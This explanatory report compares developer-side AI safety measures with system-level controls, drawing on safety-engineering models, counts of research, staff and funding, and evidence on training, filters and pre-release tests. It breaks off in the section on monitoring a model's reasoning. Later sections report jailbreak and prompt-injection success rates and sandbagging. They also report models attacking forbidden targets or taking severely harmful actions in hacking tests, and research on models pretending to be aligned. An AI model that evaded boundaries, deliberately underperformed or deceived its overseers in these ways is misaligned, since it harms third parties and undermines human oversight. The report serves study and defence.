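# System-level controls for AI risk compared with developer-side safety measures

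## What is a system-level control, and how does it differ from a developer-side measure?

In safety engineering, a *control* is any measure meant to prevent a hazard, detect it or limit its harm. A *developer-side measure* is a control designed and operated by the company that trains an AI model, such as changing how the model responds, testing it before release or setting rules for the company's own staff. A *system-level control* operates outside both the model and that company. Examples include laws, technical standards, public monitoring of accidents, a hospital's or bank's rules for how its staff use AI, and checks by the doctor or clerk using it.

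The word "system" is ambiguous here because engineers and lawyers also use it in a much narrower sense, to mean the product that someone builds around a model.

### The model and what surrounds it

Suppose a hospital's software team has built an assistant that drafts medication orders. A doctor opens a patient's record and describes the problem. The assistant retrieves the patient's age, weight, allergies and current medicines, then drafts an order with a drug, dose and schedule. The doctor approves, edits or discards the draft. An approved order goes to the pharmacy, and a nurse gives the drug. The assistant uses a large language model to write the draft. The hospital did not train this model and rents access to it from an AI company.

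*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use them). An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under a recital of the EU's 2024 AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are "essential components of AI systems" but need additions such as a user interface to become systems. On that reasoning, the European Commission treats a typical AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks over several steps, as a system.

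So the hospital's assistant is an AI system that includes the screen, the link to patient records and the standing instructions that the software team wrote for the model. Safety engineers would also count the doctor and the approval procedure as part of the system. The Act's definition covers only the machine, but the engineers' wider definition is better for working out how a patient comes to harm.

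The AI company is the *developer*, the hospital is the *deployer*, and the doctor is the *operator*. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except for private non-professional use. Instead of a "developer", the Act has a "provider", who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. Because the hospital built the assistant for its own use, it would be both a provider and a deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six categories of actor, including importers and distributors. Speaking only of developers and deployers is a simplification, but a safe one as long as readers remember that these are roles and that one organization can hold both, as a developer does when it uses its own model in its own offices.

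Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a fault lay in a model or in the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chatbot application whose makers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court found that components of the application had drawn the material out of the model, and it blamed the people who built the application rather than those who trained the model. The American face-recognition company Clearview AI relied on a similar distinction when regulators said its use of up to three billion images breached privacy. It argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law. Such disputes may be hard to settle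 partly because the terms are defined in so many ways. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms (some counted twice) and 43 of "AI model".

### Instructions down, feedback up

The idea that safety depends on many levels of society at once is older than the current worry about AI. It comes from the study of industrial accidents, particularly from Jens Rasmussen of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges the people who influence a dangerous process in levels above it: government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, and its staff, with the work itself at the bottom.

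Instructions flow down through these levels and information flows up. Government passes laws, regulators turn them into regulations, the company turns those into policy, managers turn policy into plans, and staff carry out the plans. People add local detail at each step, because a general rule cannot specify what to do with a particular valve. The information that flows up includes observations of the process, work logs, operations reviews, incident reports, accident analyses and, at the top, public opinion. Rasmussen treated the whole stack as a control system, like a thermostat. The upward flow supplies its measurements, and he wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

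Rasmussen complained that existing research gave each level its own academic discipline. Lawyers studied legislation, sociologists studied organisations, psychologists studied operators, and hardly anyone studied how the levels interacted. The capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge showed him what that approach misses. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew had each made choices that looked sensible and saved money, but none of them could see how their choices reduced a safety margin that someone else relied on. Rasmussen argued that the problem gets worse when a process has several defences, because a breach of one has no immediate visible effect and so nobody corrects it.

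The levels also change at different speeds, with technology the fastest, management slower and legislation the slowest. Rasmussen wrote that adequate detailed rules take six to ten years to develop in the United States. One response was the "general duty", which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards and leaves them to work out how. This shortens the delay, but regulators then need much better information about what companies do.

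Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed the control idea furthest. The basic unit in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) is a loop in which a controller issues instructions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller, which may be a person, software or a manager, acts on its picture of the process's state. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, either from the start or because feedback was false, missing or late. The doctor in the hospital is a controller in this sense. If the screen shows a dose without the body weight used to calculate it, the doctor lacks the feedback that would expose a mistake.

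Leveson calls many such loops, stacked from the legislature down to the operator, a safety *control structure*. She draws it in two columns, one for product development and one for operation. In her account, safety means that the structure keeps the process out of hazardous states, which can arise even when every part works to specification.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and this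 trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

No physical control failed until the vessels burst. Leveson finds weaknesses at four levels. The physical design had too few temperature sensors. In operations, the control software gave operators little help during a restart, and they had not been trained for one. Management had allowed a change of catalyst without a new test, although the new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations. Government inspectors checked each year that the right documents existed, but made only a few spot checks of whether anyone followed them. The case is good evidence that a search for broken parts would have missed most of what went wrong. It cannot prove that Leveson's method would have prevented the explosion, because it is a single accident analyzed in hindsight, and she had to guess at some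 details missing from the official report.

### Four levels for AI

Rasmussen's stack describes one company and its regulators. AI usually involves at least two companies, a developer and a deployer, so Leveson's two columns fit better. Both companies answer to public bodies, and neither has authority over the other. For most purposes four levels are enough: the model, the developing company, the deployer together with its operators, and public bodies. The public bodies level combines Rasmussen's government and regulators, while his company, management and staff levels appear in both the developer and the deployer.

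| Level | Typical controls | Feedback that should pass up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests; filters on inputs and outputs; tests for dangerous capabilities | Test results, records of what the model produced |
| Developing company | A frontier safety framework (a published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections); internal review before release; security against theft of the model | Reports to regulators and customers, warnings from staff |
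| Deployer and operator | Limits on the data and tools that the AI system can reach; staff training; human approval before an action takes effect | Incident reports to the developer and to public bodies |
| Public bodies | Laws with penalties; codes of practice (documents that set out how to meet a legal duty); incident reporting with power to order a recall | Accident investigations, public opinion |

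A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, so under Sun and colleagues' definition it belongs to the AI system and not to the model. But a filter run by the developer is still a developer-side measure, and it is in the first row because it works directly on what enters and leaves the model. If the hospital installed its own filter, that would be a system-level control, even if the code were identical.

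Suppose the assistant drafts an order for 1,800 milligrams of a drug for a child who should get 180. The developer could have trained the model itself to withhold any dose when the record contains no body weight. The developing company could also have a rule against releasing a new version to hospitals until its doses agree with those of pharmacists on a fixed set of test cases. The hospital, as deployer, could program its ordering software to block anything above a maximum dose per kilogram. The doctor, as operator, could compare the draft with the child's weight and reject it. A public regulator could collect reports of wrong doses from all hospitals and order the faulty assistant out of service.

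These controls differ in when they work and which errors they can catch. The regulator's order comes too late for the first child but may protect later ones. The trained refusal addresses only a missing weight. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, the refusal, the release test and the dose cap may all let the medication order through, because none of them involves anyone looking at the child.

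### Who operates a control, and what it acts on

Controls can also be divided into three groups: those on the developers, those within the AI itself, and those in the wider sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organisations and technology around the AI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) called for work on all three in *When tomorrow comes*, a risk assessment of an imagined combat drone commanded by artificial general intelligence.

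The division is useful because it makes the third group visible. However, it sorts controls by where they act, which misses a distinction within the first group. A developer's own release rule and a statute requiring such a rule are both controls on developers, but the company is free to drop only its own rule. Judging how much protection depends on a company's goodwill therefore requires knowing who operates a control as well as what it acts on.

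Whether a control is "developer-side" or "system-level" depends on who operates it. A law that requires developers to test their models is a system-level control because a legislature passes it and a regulator enforces it, even though it acts on the developer and, through the developer, on the model. The test itself is a developer-side measure if the company's staff run it. The law and the test have to be evaluated separately. A careful company may test well with no law in force, so evidence that testing catches faults does not show that the law has changed what companies do. A law that every company obeys may also require a useless test.

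A developer can also apply controls to deployers, as when an AI company forbids its customers to use a model for prescribing. The AI Act's definition of a "post-market monitoring system" mixes the roles further, because the law defines an activity that the provider carries out on an AI system already in use by others. One statute can also apply at several levels. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows a scope clause that covers those who put general-purpose models on the European market and, in a separate item, deployers of AI systems.

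A control can fail because it acts on the wrong thing, no matter who operates it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, but the data may already have become part of the model, and disclosures to users could not remove it.

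Who operates a control also affects what the operator can find out. If a regulator orders a test but learns the result only from the developer's report, a public control depends on a private source of information, and by Rasmussen's rule the control can be no better than that report. The inspectors at Moerdijk, who mostly checked documents, were in a similar position. To know more, a regulator would have to run some tests itself or hear directly from the hospitals where the wrong doses turn up.

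## How much safety effort goes to each level?

No single count of safety effort covers all four levels, from the model up to public bodies, but there are partial counts of research papers, recommended safety measures, staff and grant money. These mostly cover work labelled AI safety, which concentrates on models, the companies that build them and public policy. Much less of that work concerns the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, or the staff who operate it there. The counts don't measure society's total effort at each level, because they leave out nearly everyone who applies controls as part of an ordinary job.

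### Research papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities prominent in AI research. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, which covers both models before release and products already in use.

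A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" roughly halved the set of papers. One of OpenAI's language models then checked whether each remaining paper really was about safety, which removed about two-thirds of them. A language model also put each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

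The companies' safety papers concentrated on testing and *alignment*, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Policy and risks after release stayed low priorities throughout. Universities gave far more weight than the companies did to research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of patients than another.

Testing can also happen after release, when the model is part of a working system. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify testing papers and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with use after release. The estimate is rough because both models left a large portion of the papers unclassified.

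The study's best-known figures come from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers. Strauss and colleagues looked for eight topics that they considered high-risk once AI is in use: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as hiring, misinformation, factual accuracy, effects on users' behaviour, disclosure and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers after weighting, which were 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers, not of its safety papers. Medicine accounted for nine company papers and 53 university papers. The companies nearly matched the universities on accuracy, with 24 papers against 28, perhaps because factual errors also make a chatbot a worse product.

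Both percentages are rough because they rely on keyword matching. They could be too low, since the search terms given for medicine are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which could miss a paper on a prescribing assistant that mentions only doctors and patients. They could also be too high, since only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The behaviour topic also includes "reward hacking", where a model scores well in training without doing the intended task, and that is a problem for the developer to fix during training. Still, these topics would be a large part of company research only if the search had missed most of the relevant papers.

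Unpublished work is probably a bigger source of error. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and they can fix a fault that users report without writing a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Their figures measure what companies publish about AI in use, which may be much less than the companies know. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to usage data, so they had a reason to look for this gap, but their numbers don't depend on that view.

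An older count of the companies' research had similar results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on improving the use of human feedback in training, 24% on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 13% on robustness to unusual inputs and 11% on safety evaluations. None were on the safety of several AI systems interacting.

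This count cannot show that the companies neglected system-level work, because Delaney and colleagues left most of it out of their scope. They did not look for research on correcting systems already in use, on technical tools for regulators or on making the surroundings of AI safer. They explain the pattern by arguing that a company has three commercial reasons to do safety research: its reputation, present or expected regulation, and the chance that the research also improves the product. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful, which benefits the company commercially. A better dose check in a hospital's ordering software brings much less commercial benefit to the company that trained the model.

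### Proposed mitigations

A *mitigation* is an action that makes a harm less likely or less severe, which is much the same as a "control". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 mitigations extracted from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a Californian bill and several academic reports. The team tried using language models for the extraction, but they sometimes invented, merged or dropped items, so people did it instead.

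Saeri and colleagues put 295 mitigations (36%) under operational processes such as testing and monitoring, 248 (30%) under governance and oversight, 171 (21%) under transparency and accountability, and 101 (12%) under technical and security measures. The remaining 16 fitted none of these.

The four categories describe kinds of activity, not who carries them out, so these figures do not mean that 12% of the proposals are developer-side and 88% are system-level. For example, a safety committee on an AI company's board counts as governance, and the company's own release tests count as operational. Saeri and colleagues tried sorting by actor but settled on a mixture of life-cycle stage and technical versus social measures because it fit the most entries.

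The table below takes ten of their examples and asks who would normally operate each one and what it would act on.

| Example | Category in Saeri and colleagues | Who acts, and on what | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Technical | Developer, on the model | Developer-side |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Technical | Developer or deployer, on what enters and leaves the model | Depends on who runs the filter |
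| Power to veto a release | Governance | Developer's board or safety team, on the company's own decisions | Developer-side |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Operational | Usually the developer's staff, on the model | Developer-side, unless an outside body runs them |
| Identity checks on customers | Operational | Developer, on deployers and users | Developer-side |
| Automated detection of misuse | Operational | Usually the developer, on the use of its model | Developer-side |
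| Model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its limits) | Transparency | Developer, on what others know | Developer-side |
| Government access to models | Transparency | Public body, on the model and its developer | System-level |
| Training staff to understand AI | None | Deployer, on its operators | System-level |
| National AI governance institutes | None | Government, on developers and on policy | System-level |

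These ten examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so the proportions in the table aren't meaningful. But they show how a developer-side measure can fall into any of the four categories. Two of the clearest system-level entries, staff training and national institutes, are among the 16 that fit no category.

The selection of documents also favours developers. Saeri and colleagues say their sources are relevant to organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and focus less on regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. They also left out sector-specific mitigations, so a rule written only for hospital prescribing software or bank lending would not appear. The true system-level share is almost certainly well below 88%, but nobody can give a figure without sorting all 831 entries in the public database by operator.

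Even then, a count of proposals would be a poor guide to effort, because one entry can stand for a whole research field. Alignment accounts for only nine of the 831 mitigations, but 31 of Delaney and colleagues' 80 company papers were on human feedback, a single branch of alignment. The count also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries and guidance from the British government another 170, together 45% of the database. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

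### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. All of these are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one person. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess".

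The categories "technical" and "non-technical" do not correspond to developer-side and system-level, as the entries for developers and public bodies show.

| Organisation | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | None listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| EU AI Office | None listed | 50 |
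| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None listed | 10 |

A British public body has the largest technical team in the table, and two developers have governance staff. If the figures were right, the three public bodies would employ 135 safety specialists and the four developers 110.

The developers' numbers are probably much too low. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, reports a newer count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 119 at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure.

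Some of the difference comes from definitions. McAleese counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also included temporary fellows, outsiders who report faults for a reward, and people with general titles such as "member of technical staff". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams. A company that spreads safety work this way may have no clear figure to give, but without one, outsiders cannot check its claim that the estimates are too low.

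McAleese's total has the same weakness. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for earlier years upward, and suggested that the true total might be 50% larger, or even double.

Most people on McAleese's lists work at universities, non-profit organisations and small companies rather than for large developers or public bodies, and it is hard to tell from an employer's name which level their work would help. The organisations listed under interpretability have 122 technical staff, including 40 at Anthropic. A university group may learn to read a model's internal workings, but the developer is usually the one that would use the result to change the model. Another 100 people work at the three organisations listed under evaluations, one of which is the UK AI Security Institute. Their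 tests also act on models, though those that the Institute runs for its own purposes count as system-level controls.

The non-technical list is mostly policy research centres, public bodies and campaign groups. Neither list includes a hospital, a bank or any other organisation whose main connection with AI is using it. The lists also include no *sector regulators*, which are bodies that supervise one industry, such as medicines agencies.

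### Money

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

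Coefficient Giving does not divide these sums by level, but it names some of the largest grants. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Redwood studies models that pretend to be aligned. It also studies "AI control", which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it did not share its developer's aims. Coefficient Giving gave another $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The Resolution grant funds work on the model. AI control is harder to assign to a level, because either a developer or a deployer could run its monitors and access limits. Epoch AI's data could inform decisions at any level.

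These named grants may give a lopsided picture. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, invited applications for work on policy, law and international coordination. So the funder also supports work on public bodies, even though it describes the portfolio behind its headline total as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small funder, covers more donors and lists what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders also give to one another's programmes. Many entries are also guesses. For example, the $200 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is based on hiring materials that Longview has since taken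 down.

Even the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is uncertain. Manifund adds up two of the funder's public grant lists and gets $409 million, whereas Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. Manifund's number could be too high because one of those lists covers global catastrophic risks in general. But the public lists also leave out some large AI grants, including the $160 million for Resolution.

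Some of the smaller funders lean towards controls outside the developer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to give about $64 million in 2026, gets much of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres and compulsory labelling. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to reach about $100 million, supports governance work in Europe and international cooperation in Asia. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and computer attacks, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of models. Manifund estimates the foundation's giving at $250 million in 2026. Much of that could pay for system-level work, even though the foundation owns a large stake in a developer. The foundation had not published a list of these grants when Manifund updated the bulletin.

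Public bodies also help pay for research that developers would largely be the ones to apply. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, CAISI works with two government research agencies on AI Forge, a programme that pays universities about $1.5 million per award for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Counting such a body's whole budget as system-level spending would therefore be misleading.

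The philanthropic totals exclude those public budgets and the EU AI Office's. They also exclude what developers spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large sum. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai found cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, a figure assumed only to show scale, the total would exceed Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025. Philanthropy is the easiest spending to count because donors announce it, but it may be a small part of the whole.

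### The staff whom every count leaves out

In the hospital with the prescribing assistant, a pharmacist sets the maximum dose per kilogram, a software engineer programs the block, a lawyer checks the contract with the AI company, and someone in the safety office reads the incident reports. All of them operate system-level controls, but none would appear in any of the four counts. They are unlikely to publish papers with the institutions that Strauss and colleagues chose. Saeri and colleagues excluded sector-specific measures, McAleese counted organisations focused on AI safety, and the hospital pays its staff from its ordinary budget rather than a grant. The counts would also miss officials at medicines agencies and financial supervisors. McAleese's lists also omit the Italian data protection officials who banned ChatGPT in 2023.

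Small amounts of safety work in many workplaces could add up to more than the specialists do. If 2,000 hospitals each had one employee who spent a tenth of the working week checking AI tools, that would equal 200 full-time staff, twice the number McAleese lists at organisations devoted to evaluations. Banks, insurers, schools and government offices would add more. All four counts leave this work out, so they understate system-level effort, and nobody has measured by how much.

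Measuring the safety effort at each level would first require deciding what to count. A hospital's pharmacists checked doses long before any AI system drafted an order. Counting all of their work would make system-level effort look very large, even though most of that work would continue without the AI. Counting only the hours that AI has added would be fairer, but it would leave out existing checks that also catch the AI's mistakes. Developers' work raises a similar problem, as Anthropic's answer to Olson shows. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its safety.

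For these reasons, there is no good support for the claim that most of society's effort on AI safety goes into the model, or for the opposite claim. All four measures are consistent with a narrower conclusion, that little of the work labelled AI safety is about the organisations that use AI or the people who operate it. The research papers are the best evidence for this, because Strauss and colleagues searched directly for papers on medicine, finance and hiring and found few on any of them. The grants are the weakest evidence, because funders do not report their spending by level and the only information available is about the projects they choose to name. Some of the field's work does address what happens outside the developer. About 500 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate do non-technical work, and most of them are trying to inform or change what public bodies do.

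## How well do measures inside the model work?

Much AI safety research focuses on the model, so there should by now be evidence of whether that work is effective. Developers rely on four main kinds of measure: training the model towards wanted behaviour, filtering its inputs and outputs, testing it before release, and inspecting its internal workings or written reasoning.

### Training towards wanted behaviour

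A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so it learns to imitate harmful as well as helpful writing. Developers then usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their rankings. The reward model scores new answers from the original model, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a cheaper variant, an AI model does the ranking.

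A model can misbehave even when nobody is attacking it, for example by inventing a fact or going beyond its instructions. Training against this succeeds if the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, even in situations the training did not cover, and the model remains as capable as before.

People who rank a model's answers see the text but not its consequences. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that many harms come from how people use a model, which nobody can judge from isolated examples. A ranker might prefer a clear, polite medication order without knowing that the dose is wrong for the child who will receive it. They also cite an experiment in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Their argument is mostly about what feedback can capture, and doesn't show how much training reduces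 the failures that people can recognise.

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The study covered ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information. For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

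The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that brought no improvement on one test therefore got a total of zero, so agents could not win by excelling at a single test. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

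For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is weaker than the figures suggest, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable either.

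Most of the experiment used models with about two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than companies' best commercial models. A further trial improved all ten behaviours together on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. More seriously, the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked towards only one test. Training can therefore fix a failure that someone has already defined and can measure in several ways. If a prescribing assistant mishandles children's weights, someone has to notice the problem and write good tests for it before training can fix it.

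Training has also improved the large models that people use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest flagship model, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, both models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI counted how often they caused outcomes such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, both with and without a "confirmation policy" (written instructions on when to stop and ask the user).

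| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the instructions, Astra did much better than the older model, which suggests that changes to the model caused the improvement. But the instructions more than halved the older model's failure rate without any retraining. A 3% failure rate on deliberately difficult tasks also doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary work.

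### Filters and the effort needed to defeat them

Refusal training and filters are meant to stop people who deliberately seek help with something such as a biological weapon. Such safeguards succeed if defeating them takes more time, skill or money than most attackers have, and if legitimate questions still get through.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that effort by attacking safeguards in partnership with the companies that built them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later model's safeguards took more than seven hours to defeat, about 40 times as long, and required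 a new attack. AISI had still defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested by the time of the report.

The comparison covers one heavily defended topic and only two models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

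Davies attributes the gains to company investment in extra filters and training, since more capable models were only slightly harder to defeat. Data from a public attack competition support him, with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. If he is right, a company can also choose to protect one topic and neglect another.

An independent comparison in July 2026 found an even wider spread between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI reports running the same automated attacks on four models. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a technique that worked on more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 failed in every domain for $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and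 GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that defeating either one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The two good results are consistent with AISI's record of defeating every safeguard it tested. FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. Experts were still effective in 2026, when AISI needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

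An attacker can usually try several models, so one company's strong safeguards cannot protect the public from another company's poorly protected model. Models whose parameters anyone can download are even less secure, because users can remove the filters and cheaply train the models to stop refusing requests. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models still allow time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread.

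A defence is also more likely to fail against repeated attempts than its average result suggests. Some attacks hide instructions in a document that the model reads, such as a referral letter sent to the hospital. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. The security company Gray Swan used a collection of 1,810 proven attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. It estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

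### Tests before release

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit a flaw in well-protected software. Behaviour tests measure what the model tends to do when it has the chance. For both, testers write tasks that represent the hazard and run the model on them many times, since its answers vary. A program, a person or another model grades the results. The developer can then add protections or withhold the model, if its release policy requires that. A test does not remove hazards, so it succeeds when it reveals a problem that would otherwise appear after release.

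Capability tests can easily miss an ability. What a model can do depends partly on the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, and AISI raised one model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving that software. AISI later found that measured capability also changes when testers let a model use more computing power. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing might therefore succeed with better software or more computing power. Models can also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, when told to. As of December 2025, AISI had not found a model doing this unprompted during a test.

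Behaviour tests of the same tendency can give opposite results. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target in a neighbouring system that the model was not allowed to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

In a different test, reported in the same OpenAI document, AISI simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500. No real systems were within reach in either version. OpenAI had warned that Astra's result of zero in the earlier test did not show it would respect every boundary, and AISI's result supports that warning. A hospital would have to know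 which kind of instructions its staff write to tell which figure applied.

The companies' own tests can also miss the most important case. After its models reached real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misconduct. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Tests after an accident can stop a company from repeating it, but predicting an accident is much harder.

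### Reading the model's reasoning and internal state

Many current models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of misconduct. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally. They may train a *probe*, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers associated with, for example, deception.

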